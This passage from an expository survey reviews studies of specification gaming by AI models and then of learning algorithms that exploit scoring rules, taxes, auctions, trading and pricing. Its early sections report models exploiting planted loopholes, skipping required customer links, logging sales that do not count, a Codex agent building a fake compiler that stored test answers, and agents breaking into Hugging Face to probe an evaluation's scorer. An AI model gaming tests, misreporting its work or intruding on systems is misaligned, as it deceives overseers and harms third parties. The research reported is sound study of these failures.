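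The measured rate of cheating also depends on which loopholes are available. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* plants loopholes in text-based games and automatically records when a model uses one. Across 12 models, the average rate ranged from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, but the ranking changed with the loophole. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of any model, 8 per cent, when the loophole was a bug in the game's code, and one of the highest, 34 per cent, when it was a file containing the opponent's instructions. A model's average rate is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave when given a new kind of loophole.

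*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models in eight settings, five of which involve no code. In one of these five, a customer service model must send every customer a link for rating its performance, and the researchers compare how often it leaves out the link for rude and friendly customers. In another, a model that has not met its sales quota can reach it only by recording a sale that doesn't count. In a third, a model sorts a user's email, which includes a message that recommends replacing the model with a better assistant.

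Every leading model they tested sometimes gamed in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Some settings are less convincing than others. In one multiple-choice test, the model learns that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer, and a model that chooses it might reasonably believe that the user wants that answer. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues concede that some tasks may be ambiguous, but note that in most settings at least one model rarely gamed. Gaming is harder to excuse in the customer service test, because the instructions told the model to share the link and made no exception for rude customers.

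### The effect of reinforcement learning

In Thaman's table, the models with the highest exploit rates are those whose developers relied most on reinforcement learning to teach reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero are the clearest comparison because they share a design and the same initial training on text. V3 then learned mainly from examples of good answers, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement and had an exploit rate 23 times as high. Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association but not a clean experiment, because the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

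Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning. The rate of gaming rose in all four, by between 32 and 170 per cent. One pair also starts from DeepSeek-V3, but ends with R1, a relative of R1-Zero, and its rate rose by only 56 per cent. The two studies agree on the direction of the change but differ greatly on its size, which must depend heavily on the tasks and the details of training. Across all four pairs, the average increase was 301 per cent in the programming settings and 43 per cent in the others. Much of the reinforcement learning used programming and mathematics problems, so the models may have picked up habits there that they carried over to similar tasks.

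The best evidence of cause and effect comes from *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers controlled the training themselves. Each of their puzzles describes several toy trains and identifies those that go east. The model must state a rule, such as that trains with a red car go east. A lenient checker only tests whether the answer sorts the given trains correctly, so it also accepts a bare list of the eastbound trains. A stricter checker renames the trains before applying the answer, so a list of the old names fails.

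Helff and colleagues trained two identical models, changing only the checker. With the lenient checker, a gap between the model's score and its score on the stricter test appeared midway through training and kept growing. With the strict checker, the gap stayed close to zero. In this experiment, reinforcement learning produced gaming only when the checker accepted the wrong kind of answer. The result covers only one type of puzzle, but commercial models show the same pattern on it. GPT-5-mini gave no list-like answers at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the medium one and 84 at the highest, while GPT-4o and other models without this kind of training gave none.

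Stricter checking also helps after training. Thaman put the grader's files out of the agents' reach, protected the scoring code and had the system verify each step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the models completed almost as many tasks as before. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues instead told the models not to use the specific loophole. The rate fell, though not to zero, in every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. Both remedies work best against exploits that somebody has already thought of.

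### Long programming tasks

The tasks in SpecBench, which compares agents' scores on visible and hidden tests, are much longer. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines of code for a program that reads a common data format to 110,000 for the core of an operating system. The largest gap between an agent's two scores was 21 percentage points on tasks of fewer than 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of more than 25,000. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

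In one run, OpenAI's coding agent Codex produced a fake compiler. A compiler translates code into instructions a machine can execute, but this one had stored the correct outputs for the visible test programs. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The software that managed the run compared the two by their visible scores and discarded the genuine one, so the failure was partly due to the selection procedure.

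Zhao and colleagues inspected a sample of the programs and found that deliberate exploits of this kind were rare. A more typical failure was a database program that handled each command correctly on its own but could not combine them. It passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Whether the cause was cheating or lack of skill hardly matters to a customer who sees only the test report.

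Zhao and colleagues tried making the visible tests more thorough by adding ones that combined several features. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy a larger set of conflicting demands. Giving agents more attempts did not reliably help either, and in several settings the worst gaps widened.

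### An evaluation as an institution

People who did not run an evaluation of a language model also use its results. Companies quote them when they release a model, and governments and forecasters use them to judge how fast the technology is advancing. One of the most widely cited measures is the *time horizon* published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

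In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model had cheated. There is no neutral way to count them. Treating a cheated run as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly. Treating it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving it out skews the sample toward easier tasks if models cheat more on hard ones. METR said that its June figures were not robust, and it had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

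The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest, so people could cite METR to argue either that progress is fast or that it isn't. Researchers could see what had gone wrong with the boat by watching a video, but METR could not say how capable the model was even after detecting the cheating.

Specification gaming can also affect organisations that have nothing to do with the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR reported in August that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

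## What learning agents do to taxes, scoring rules, auctions and trading

Lenders, tax authorities and auction houses also set rules for people and programs that adapt to them. A borrower or taxpayer acting alone can exploit a badly written rule. In an auction or financial market, a program's earnings also depend on what its rivals have learned, so two programs can end up in a profitable pattern that neither could have produced alone.

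### Credit scores

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model the scoring of applicants as a game with two moves. First, a designer publishes a rule *f* that accepts or rejects people according to their features, such as their income or savings. Each person then decides whether to change her features from *x* to *x′*, which costs her *c*(*x*, *x′*). She picks the *x′* that maximizes

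*f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*),

where *f* is 1 if the rule accepts her and −1 if it rejects her. Getting from rejection to acceptance is therefore worth 2, and she will change her features only if that costs less than 2. The designer wants the decisions to be correct for the features people had originally.

Suppose a bank regards anyone with more than 5,000 euros in savings as a good borrower, and checks the balance on the day of the application. Applicants are willing to borrow up to 2,000 euros from relatives for the day, at a cost of 1 for each 1,000 euros. If the bank publishes a threshold of 5,000, everyone with more than 3,000 can top up and get a loan. If it publishes 7,000, only people with more than 5,000 do so, and the bank's decisions are correct again. But a good borrower with 5,500 euros then has to borrow another 1,500 to qualify. The model ignores this expense because the designer's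 payoff counts only accuracy.

The bank could work out the right threshold because it knew what topping up would cost. In an example from Hardt and colleagues, a school notices that pupils with more books at home do better, and parents then fill their attics with unread books. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. When costs work this way, Hardt and colleagues' efficient method can place everyone on a single scale and find a cut-off that gets close to the best possible accuracy. For costs in general, they prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding even a locally optimal rule is probably intractable too.

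Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily change some features of a message, but removing the link to his malware would defeat the point of sending it. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers gamed only a little and the estimates of how hard each feature was to change were wrong. Many lenders instead keep their scoring rules secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt this will work for long, since rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the decisions.

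In this model, nobody becomes a better borrower by changing her features. Real applicants sometimes do, and in 2018 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proposed a model in which people choose among several activities, only some of which the designer wants to encourage. For example, a bank might score applicants on their debt as a share of their credit limits. An applicant can improve this ratio by repaying debt or by opening a credit card she doesn't need. If opening a card takes less effort, giving the ratio more weight only increases her incentive to open one. The bank needs another feature, such as total debt, that improves when she repays but not when she opens a card. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if people can get equally good features with less effort in some other way, no scheme that rewards better features will make them choose the activity the designer wants. When such a scheme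 can work, a weighted sum of the features is enough.

A bank that doesn't know its applicants' costs can wait for them to respond to its rule, then refit the rule to the new data. Juan Perdomo and colleagues analysed this in 2020 under the name *performative prediction*, which covers any prediction that changes what it predicts. Suppose the bank wants applicants to have 3,000 euros of genuine savings, and each year sets its threshold at 3,000 plus the padding it found in last year's balances. If applicants pad by 40 per cent of the threshold, a threshold that starts at 3,000 rises to 4,200, then 4,680, then 4,872, and approaches 5,000. At 5,000, applicants pad by 2,000, so the bank has no reason to change the threshold.

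If each extra euro on the threshold brought more than a euro of extra padding, the threshold would keep rising forever. Perdomo and colleagues found a similar condition for the general case. Retraining settles if the data's sensitivity to the rule, multiplied by the fitted rule's sensitivity to the data, is less than 1. The rule it settles on is the best one for the data it produces, but applicants still borrow from their relatives at a threshold of 5,000, and a different rule might have produced better data.

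### Taxes

In 2020, Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and colleagues at the software company Salesforce published a simulation called the AI Economist. Simulated workers with different skills collect wood and stone, trade them and earn money by building houses. Each worker learns to get the best combination of income and leisure, while another program learns to set tax rates that balance equality against productivity.

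Some workers learned to alternate between high and low incomes from one tax period to the next. This pays when the tax rate falls as income rises. Suppose the rate is 50 per cent on the first 50 and 10 per cent on anything above that. A worker who earns 50 in each of two years pays 25 each time. A worker who earns nothing in the first year and 100 in the second pays 25 on the first half of her income and 5 on the rest. Both have earned 100, but she has paid 20 less in tax. Swapping the two rates reverses the incentive:

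| Schedule | Total tax on 50 and 50 | Total tax on 0 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on the first 50, 10% above | 50 | 30 |
| 10% on the first 50, 50% above | 10 | 30 |

Most real income taxes have rising rates, which encourage people to spread their income evenly across years if they can. But some poor households effectively face falling rates, because they lose benefits as they begin to earn, and this encourages them to bunch their income into fewer years. A tax on average income over several years would remove both incentives.

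Each worker in the simulation could exploit the schedule alone, without collusion. The harm was limited. Zheng and colleagues reported that their learned tax policy improved the balance between equality and productivity by 16 per cent over a leading formula from tax theory, even though workers gamed it. The tax program learned alongside the workers, so it could respond to their tricks much faster than a legislature could. However, the simulated workers and their economy were very simple, so the figure is weak evidence of what a real tax reform would achieve.

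### Auctions with two learning bidders

In a *first-price* auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. In a *second-price* auction, the highest bidder also wins but pays the second-highest bid. A second-price bidder can do no better than bid what the item is worth to her, since her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. A first-price bidder has to bid less than the item is worth to her to make a profit, and how much less depends on what she expects her rivals to bid.

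In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two programs compete repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each of them. The programs could bid anything from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. They learned by a simple form of Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, keeping one running estimate of value for each bid and no record of earlier auctions. Each of the thousand runs consisted of a million auctions. In a single auction, both bidders would bid 0.95 in equilibrium under either first-price or second-price rules. The programs learned to do this in the second-price auctions, where the seller earned 0.95, but in the first-price auctions the seller earned an average of 0.24.

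The theory of repeated games didn't predict this. It predicts that patient bidders who can threaten each other will find it about equally easy to keep bids low in both formats, and that taking turns to win will be easier in second-price auctions. These programs had no memory of past auctions, so they could not have carried out such threats.

Instead, the bids moved around without settling, but they stayed low. Suppose both programs are bidding 0.30 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time, for an average profit of 0.35. Program A then tries 0.35, wins every auction and earns 0.65. Program B earns nothing, so it tries other bids until it also reaches 0.35. Each again wins half the time, but its average profit is now only 0.325. A's profit estimate for 0.30 still dates from when both programs were bidding it, so 0.30 soon looks better and A goes back. If B happens to try a low bid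 at about the same time, both return to 0.30.

In a second-price auction, A would pay 0.30 whether it bid 0.35 or 0.80, so it has no incentive to lower its bid towards B's. B wins nothing until it matches A's bid, and the two tend to meet at a higher price than before. This repeats until both reach 0.95.

Banchio and Skrzypacz considered several explanations for the difference between the formats and designed a simulation to test each one:

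| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price bidders have a best bid that doesn't depend on their rival | Mix the two payment rules, so that no such bid exists | Mixtures close to second-price still became competitive |
| Fewer of the higher bids are profitable in a first-price auction | Let the programs try only neighbouring bids | The difference remained |
| Programs in second-price auctions never discover low bids | Start both programs at 0.40 | Second-price bids rose to the equilibrium, but first-price bids stayed low |
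| First-price winners want to win by as little as possible | Push the programs towards lower bids in both formats | Second-price bids also tended to stay below the equilibrium |

The last explanation did best, but its test was the least direct. The test showed that downward pressure can keep bids low, but not that the programs' own incentive to win by a small margin is strong enough to do so.

Bids didn't fall all the way to 0.05 because a bid that low hardly ever wins while the programs are still trying bids at random, so the programs learn to avoid it. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added useless negative bids, 0.05 won more often in this early period and the programs settled on it more often. A minimum price of 0.2 roughly cut off the bids below it but did not restore competition. Adding a third learning bidder made low bids harder to sustain, but low bids came back when the programs gave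 more weight to future profit.

Bids came much closer to the equilibrium when the simulations told bidders after each auction what bid they would have needed to win. A program can then calculate what every possible bid would have earned and update all its estimates at once. After both programs have moved to 0.35, A calculates that 0.30 would now earn nothing, so it has no incentive to go back. The bids rose almost to the equilibrium, sometimes stopping at 0.90.

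Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it switched its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price. Banchio and Skrzypacz see this as strong support for their result. The change shows that an auctioneer can adopt the remedy, but not that the remedy raised bids. Banchio and Skrzypacz also warn that it could backfire if bidders switched to programs that remember their rivals' bids, since those programs could learn to punish rivals.

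*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) gives a more general theory of the same effect. Two programs that experiment independently can still make similar errors at the same time, because each one's profit depends on what both do. These shared errors keep pulling them back towards low bids or high prices. The errors disappear when a program updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, including those it rarely takes. In their model of search advertising, the programs can also learn to divide the keywords among themselves, so that each advertiser wins some cheaply.

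### How far the auction result extends

Later experiments have made the contrast between the two formats look less general. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the low bids depend on the programs' initial estimates. Banchio and Skrzypacz had set these unusually high so that the programs would try every bid before settling down. This is a standard technique, but an advertiser's software need not use it.

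*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) tested more kinds of bidding program. With Q-learning bidders and fixed values, the auction format made almost no difference to revenue on average. Second-price auctions earned more with two other learning methods, as in the original experiment, but first-price auctions earned more with programs that spread an advertiser's budget over time. An auctioneer therefore can't choose the better format without knowing what software the bidders use, and bidders can change their software after the format is chosen.

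Advertisers might also notice that their programs are learning badly and adjust the settings. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2026) lets two owners choose, before the game begins, how much their Q-learning programs explore. He proves that, for a class of games that includes both auction formats, both owners earn more in every equilibrium than they would in the one-shot equilibrium. The owners still compete a little through their settings, because a program that explores more can spend longer exploiting a cooperative rival. Both therefore choose more exploration than would be best for them jointly. The theorem doesn't establish how much more they earn, so it is consistent with bids staying very close to 0.95 in a second-price auction.

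The original figures of 0.95 and 0.24 are thus a poor guide to how much a real auctioneer would lose by choosing one format over the other. The explanation for the low bids is more robust than the size of the effect, but it applies only to programs that learn mainly about the bids they make and rarely correct old estimates of other bids. None of these simulations can show whether large advertisers use software that learns this way.

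### Trading less to earn more

The owner of a large grid battery buys power when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. Each purchase raises the low price slightly, and each sale lowers the high one. If several owners leave some capacity unused, the gap stays wide and they may all earn more, while other users pay more for power at busy times. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin simulated such a market, in which a few battery owners used simple learning programs whose only inputs were past prices and their own profits. The programs soon reached outcomes that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin thought the cause could be too little exploration rather than great sophistication, which fits what happened in the first-price auctions.

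Investors with private information have a similar incentive to limit their trading. Suppose a share trades at 100, but two speculators know that it is worth 112, and each share they buy raises the price for both of them by 1. If each buys 4 shares, the price rises to 108 and each makes 16. If each buys only 3, the price rises to 106 and each makes 18. But if one buys 4 while the other buys 3, the first makes 20. The speculators face the same temptation as the two kiosk owners. If they resist that temptation, the price stays further from the share's true value, so other investors learn less from the price.

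Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a more realistic version of this market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their speculators are Q-learning programs that receive the asset's true value but no information about one another's orders. The programs trade alongside *noise traders*, who buy and sell at random, and investors who respond to the price but ignore news about the asset. A market maker sets the price. The programs learned two ways to earn more than they would in a competitive equilibrium.

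The first is a *price trigger*, a strategy the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter described in 1984. Each program trades cautiously as long as the price stays close to what cautious trading would produce. If the price moves too far, they all trade aggressively for a while, which reduces everyone's profit. This deters a program from buying the fourth share. The strategy works only if the price reliably shows what the others have done, because a large random order can look just like cheating. Informed trades must also move the price only slightly, or there will be little profit to protect. Dou and colleagues prove that fully rational speculators can't sustain this strategy when there is a lot of random trading or prices already follow true values closely.

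In those conditions the programs earned high profits anyway, because they learned badly. A program that trades aggressively makes a large loss when random orders move the price against it. After a few such losses, its estimate of what aggressive trading earns may fall so low that it stops trading that way, and the estimate is never corrected. An estimate raised by good luck does get corrected, because the program keeps using the strategy. Over time the programs therefore discard too many aggressive strategies, and because they all trade cautiously, they all earn more. In slides for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) labels the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

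Both routes make the market less liquid and its prices less informative, but they respond differently to a change in conditions:

| | Price triggers | Biased learning |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of less random trading on collusive profits | They rise | They fall |
| Effect of giving future profit more weight | They rise | Little change |
| Who mainly loses | Investors who ignore news about the asset | Noise traders |

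An investigator who could rerun the programs under different conditions could use these differences to tell which route the programs had taken, but a record of high profits alone would not be enough.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", counting 322 uses of it and its variants in a paper whose abstract denies any agreement, communication or intent. "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" he asks. The price triggers are collusion in the economists' strict sense, which doesn't require an agreement, though Brown has a point about the word's everyday meaning. His objection is much stronger for biased learning, which isn't collusion even in the strict sense because no program punishes another.

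A more serious doubt is whether the result would survive competition between trading firms. All the programs in the simulation use the same method with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say that this helps to produce both kinds of collusion, though it isn't strictly necessary. They argue that firms would avoid adopting a better program because rivals would then upgrade too, until nobody made much profit. But the first firm to upgrade would profit in the meantime, so the argument works only if firms already show the restraint it is supposed to explain. Many firms may still end up with similar software because they build on the same underlying models. Dou and colleagues describe their simulations as a qualitative proof of concept and offer no evidence that trading programs in real markets have learned either strategy.

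Their more recent work, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), studies programs that plan ahead. The market includes *positive-feedback investors*, who buy when prices have been rising and sell when they have been falling. If informed speculators buy heavily at the same time, these investors follow and push the price up further. The speculators can then sell to them at well above the true value. These programs profit by trading too much and then reversing, whereas the earlier ones profited by trading too little.

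This kind of cooperation is harder to sustain than a high price. Once a large bubble has formed, each speculator wants to sell before the others do. And if no bubble forms, the others have little to take away from a speculator who didn't join in. Dou reports that programs with an explicit planning component nevertheless learned to cooperate in simulations, without communicating, by combining several price triggers. When positive-feedback trading was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles and then exploited them. Goldstein adds that the coordinated selling at the end resembles a crash, and that prices become more volatile.

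## How two pricing algorithms learned to charge high prices

The best-known simulation of algorithmic pricing uses a much simpler market than a stock exchange. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices for two competing firms until the programs' behaviour stopped changing. Prices ended up well above the competitive level. Earlier simulations had produced high prices too, but Calvano and colleagues also examined the programs' strategies and concluded that each program had learned to punish the other for cutting its price.

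### Two firms and their customers

Each firm sells one product, which costs it 1 per unit. The products are similar but not identical, so a firm that charges slightly more than its rival loses some customers rather than all of them. Customers can also buy nothing. The share who buy from firm 1 follows a *logit* formula, which economists often use to study real industries:

*q*₁ = *e*^((*a* − *p*₁)/*μ*) / [*e*^((*a* − *p*₁)/*μ*) + *e*^((*a* − *p*₂)/*μ*) + *e*^(*a*₀/*μ*)]

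Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two prices, *a* is the quality of each product, *a*₀ is the appeal of buying nothing, and *μ* measures how much customers' tastes differ. Calvano and colleagues set *a* to 2, *a*₀ to 0 and *μ* to 1/4. If both firms charge 1.80, each sells to 41 per cent of the customers and makes a profit of 0.33. If firm 1 cuts its price to 1.60, its share rises to 61 per cent and its profit to 0.36, while firm 2's share falls to 27 per cent. Like the kiosk owners, each firm can gain at the other's expense by charging less.

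If the firms competed only once, both would charge about 1.47 in equilibrium. A monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.93. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists these benchmarks and the profits that go with them. To place a result between the two, Calvano and colleagues use the *profit gain*:

Δ = (*π* − *π*ᴺ) / (*π*ᴹ − *π*ᴺ)

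where *π* is the average profit per firm, *π*ᴺ the competitive profit and *π*ᴹ the monopoly profit. A profit gain of 0.85 therefore means a profit of 0.223 + 0.85 × (0.3375 − 0.223), or about 0.320. If both firms charge the same price, the three levels compare as follows:

| | Price | Profit per firm | Customers who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive (Δ = 0) | 1.47 | 0.223 | 6% |
| Δ = 0.85 | 1.77 | 0.320 | 16% |
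| Monopoly (Δ = 1) | 1.93 | 0.338 | 27% |

The price in the middle row is about two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. As the price rises, profit increases quickly at first but hardly at all near the monopoly price, so firms can capture most of the monopoly profit at a lower price.

### The learning rule

Each program chooses among 15 evenly spaced prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Before choosing, it sees the prices both programs charged in the previous period. There are 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs, or *states*. For each state, the program's table holds 15 numbers, one for each price it could charge next, for a total of 3,375 cells. The number in a cell, called a *Q-value*, estimates the total profit the program will earn, now and later, if it charges that price in that state and afterward always charges the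 price with the highest number for the state it is in.

The *discount factor* *δ* is 0.95, so a profit of 1 in the next period is worth 0.95 now. A profit of 0.32 in every period is therefore worth 0.32 / (1 − 0.95) = 6.4.

When a program charges price *p* in state *s*, it earns a profit *π* and the market moves to a new state *s′*. The program then updates one cell:

new *Q*(*s*, *p*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *p*) + *α* × [*π* + *δ* × (highest *Q*-value in state *s′*)]

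The learning rate *α* determines how much weight the latest experience gets. Suppose *α* is 0.15, the old value is 6.00, the program earns 0.32, and the highest value in the new state is 6.20. The latest experience gives a value of 0.32 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.21, so the estimate rises to 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × 6.21 = 6.03. The other 3,374 cells don't change.

This rule lets a program learn that cutting its price is a bad idea, even though it has no concept of retaliation. If the rival tends to charge low prices after a cut, the state after the cut will have low Q-values, and the update then carries those values back to the cell for the cut itself.

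A program explores, by picking a price at random, with probability *e*^(−*βt*), where *t* is the number of periods so far. Otherwise it charges the price with the highest Q-value in the current state. It explores in almost every period at the start and hardly ever at the end. With *β* at 0.00001, the middle of the range that Calvano and colleagues tried, a program still explores 37 per cent of the time after 100,000 periods, but only about once in 22,000 periods after a million.

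Nobody instructed the programs to collude, and they had no way to communicate. They had no information about demand or about how the rival chose its prices, and they treated those prices as part of the state. However, Calvano and colleagues used the demand formula to set the tables' starting values, which were what each price would earn against a rival choosing at random. This doesn't seem to have mattered much, since the profit gain stayed well above 70 per cent with other starting values.

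### Where the prices settled

A single Q-learning program in an unchanging environment will eventually find the best strategy, under fairly mild conditions, but two that learn at the same time may not. Calvano and colleagues therefore checked whether the programs had finished learning. They counted a session as complete when neither program's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 states for 100,000 periods in a row.

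Nearly all sessions passed this test. They took 850,000 periods on average when *α* and *β* were in the middle of their ranges. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for every combination of 100 values of *α* and 100 values of *β*, and the average profit gain always fell between 70 and 90 per cent.

They studied one combination in more detail, which had an average profit gain of 85 per cent. Although the two programs were identical at the start, they settled on a single shared price in only 28 per cent of the sessions. In another 37 per cent, each program kept to its own price, and in the rest, prices cycled, usually over two periods.

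In about half of these sessions, each program ended up playing a best response to the other in the states they visited, and in the rest they came close. Across all sessions, the average program gave up only 0.2 per cent of the profit it could have earned against its rival's final strategy, so its owner would have gained almost nothing by replacing it with a cleverer one at that stage. The programs' strategies were less refined in states they no longer visited, and together they very rarely formed an equilibrium across all states.

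This check matters because programs can also keep prices high by learning badly. In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) had already simulated firms that choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Their Q-learning firms usually produced less than the equilibrium amount, which pushes up the price, though they seldom reached full collusion. Calvano and colleagues point out that production fell even further when the programs had no memory and maximized only immediate profit. Such programs can't punish a rival or be deterred by the threat of punishment, so they may have failed to find their best strategy.

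### How patience can support a high price

Firms don't need to make mistakes to keep prices high. The kiosks' threat, to charge the competitive price for good after any cut, can also protect the monopoly price if the firms are patient enough. Let *π*ᴰ be the profit from the best possible cut during the one period before the other firm reacts. A firm that never cuts its price earns *π*ᴹ in every period, worth *π*ᴹ/(1 − *δ*) in total. A firm that cuts now earns *π*ᴰ once and *π*ᴺ in every later period. Keeping the price high is at least as good if

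*π*ᴹ/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *π*ᴰ + *δπ*ᴺ/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* and rearranging gives

*δ* ≥ (*π*ᴰ − *π*ᴹ) / (*π*ᴰ − *π*ᴺ).

For the two kiosks, the threshold is (90 − 80)/(90 − 50) = 0.25. In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, a firm whose rival charges the monopoly price earns the most, 0.412, by charging about 1.66. The threshold there is therefore (0.412 − 0.3375)/(0.412 − 0.223), or about 0.39, far below the programs' discount factor of 0.95.

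The condition shows that a high price can be an equilibrium, but not that the programs will find it by trial and error. Charging the competitive price forever is also an equilibrium, and patient firms can sustain many prices in between. But if threats keep prices high, prices should fall when the programs become impatient or lose their memory.

This is mostly what happened. With a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain was only 16 per cent. Even that overstates the effect, because the competitive price was not among the 15 available, and charging the next price up would alone have produced a gain of 12 per cent. Programs without memory also priced almost competitively, unlike those in Lambin's later simulations. But when Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor below 0.35, the profit gain rose slightly instead of falling. They think this is a side effect of the learning rule,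 in which the discount factor also influences how quickly new information replaces old.

### Forcing one firm to cut its price

Calvano and colleagues then tested the threat directly. After the programs had settled, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period, to the price that would earn it the most before the rival could react. The rival kept following its learned strategy, and the first program returned to its own in the next period. Economists call the path of prices after such a disturbance an *impulse response*.

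Suppose both programs have settled at 1.78, one of the more common outcomes. If one firm's program then makes the best cut, to about 1.60, that firm's profit rises from 0.32 to 0.35. In the next period, the rival lowers its price by about 13 per cent, to 1.54 on average, and the first program charges only slightly more. With both prices near 1.54, each firm earns about 0.25, so the first firm has already lost more than twice what it gained. Prices then climb back, usually within five to seven periods. Counting all later periods, Calvano and colleagues found that the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

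They also tried smaller cuts, which provide some of their best evidence of punishment. After a small cut, both programs lowered their prices further in the next period before raising them again. This is consistent with punishment, whereas a system that simply drifted back to its resting point would not be expected to move further away first. Across the settings of *α* and *β*, the profit gain was also higher where the rival's price cut was deeper, with a correlation of 0.76.

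Calvano and colleagues interpret this behavior as collusion in the economists' strict sense. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the pattern in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) but dispute that it shows an effective punishment.

The programs never learned the permanent price war used in the derivation above. Calvano and colleagues suggest this is because one of the programs will sooner or later cut its price by accident while they are still exploring, and a permanent price war would then trap both. With the strategies they did learn, prices returned to their usual level from any of the 225 states in 92 per cent of sessions.

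### More difficult markets

Calvano and colleagues changed the market in several ways, one at a time, and the profit gain usually fell but never came close to zero:

| Change | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm's unit cost is half the other's | 76% |
| Smaller random changes in demand | 80% |
| Larger random changes in demand | 70% |
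| One firm enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |
| Identical products | Above 77% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |

The drop occurs partly because collusion gets harder with more firms, as economists expect, and partly because the programs have larger tables to explore. A third firm increases each program's table from 3,375 cells to about 50,000, and a fourth increases it to more than 750,000. With the same amount of exploration, the programs try each cell far less often. When Calvano and colleagues let three programs explore more, the profit gain went back up to about 75 per cent.

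Unequal costs should also make collusion harder, because the firms have to settle how to share the profit as well as what price to charge. The programs still colluded, but in a way that gave the higher-cost firm a disproportionate share of the gain. This lowered total profit, because joint profit is highest when the lower-cost firm makes more of the sales.

The evidence for collusion is weakest when a firm enters and leaves at random. Both programs played best responses in fewer than 10 per cent of those sessions, and a price cut was often profitable. Profits were still well above the competitive level, but poor learning could account for much of the difference. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tested lasting changes in one firm's costs, which could make an innocent price cut look like cheating. They also thought that programs of different types might find it harder to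 coordinate.

### Firms that take turns

In this market, both firms set their prices simultaneously. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, considers this unrealistic for pricing software and makes the firms take turns instead. Each price lasts two periods, and a program chooses its next price knowing only its rival's current price. The products are identical, so the cheaper firm gets every customer.

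With seven possible prices, 667 of Klein's 1,000 runs ended in a collusive equilibrium, meaning that profits were above his competitive benchmark and each program was playing a best response to the other. In 241 of these runs, both programs charged the monopoly price. When Klein forced one program to cut its price in those 241 runs, a price war followed and the firm lost money overall. In each run, the price then returned to the monopoly level in a single jump. Because the jumps came at different times, the average price across runs rose gradually, as it had for Calvano and colleagues.

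With 25 possible prices, the programs almost never reached an equilibrium. They repeatedly undercut each other by small steps until one raised its price sharply, and then the undercutting began again. Economists call this an *Edgeworth cycle* and have observed similar patterns in petrol prices. In each run, the same program always raised the price, while its rival undercut it and earned more. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, but the program that kept raising the price could usually have done better with another strategy. Klein's results are therefore stronger evidence that learning programs raise prices than that they find collusive equilibria.

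### Changing demand and costs

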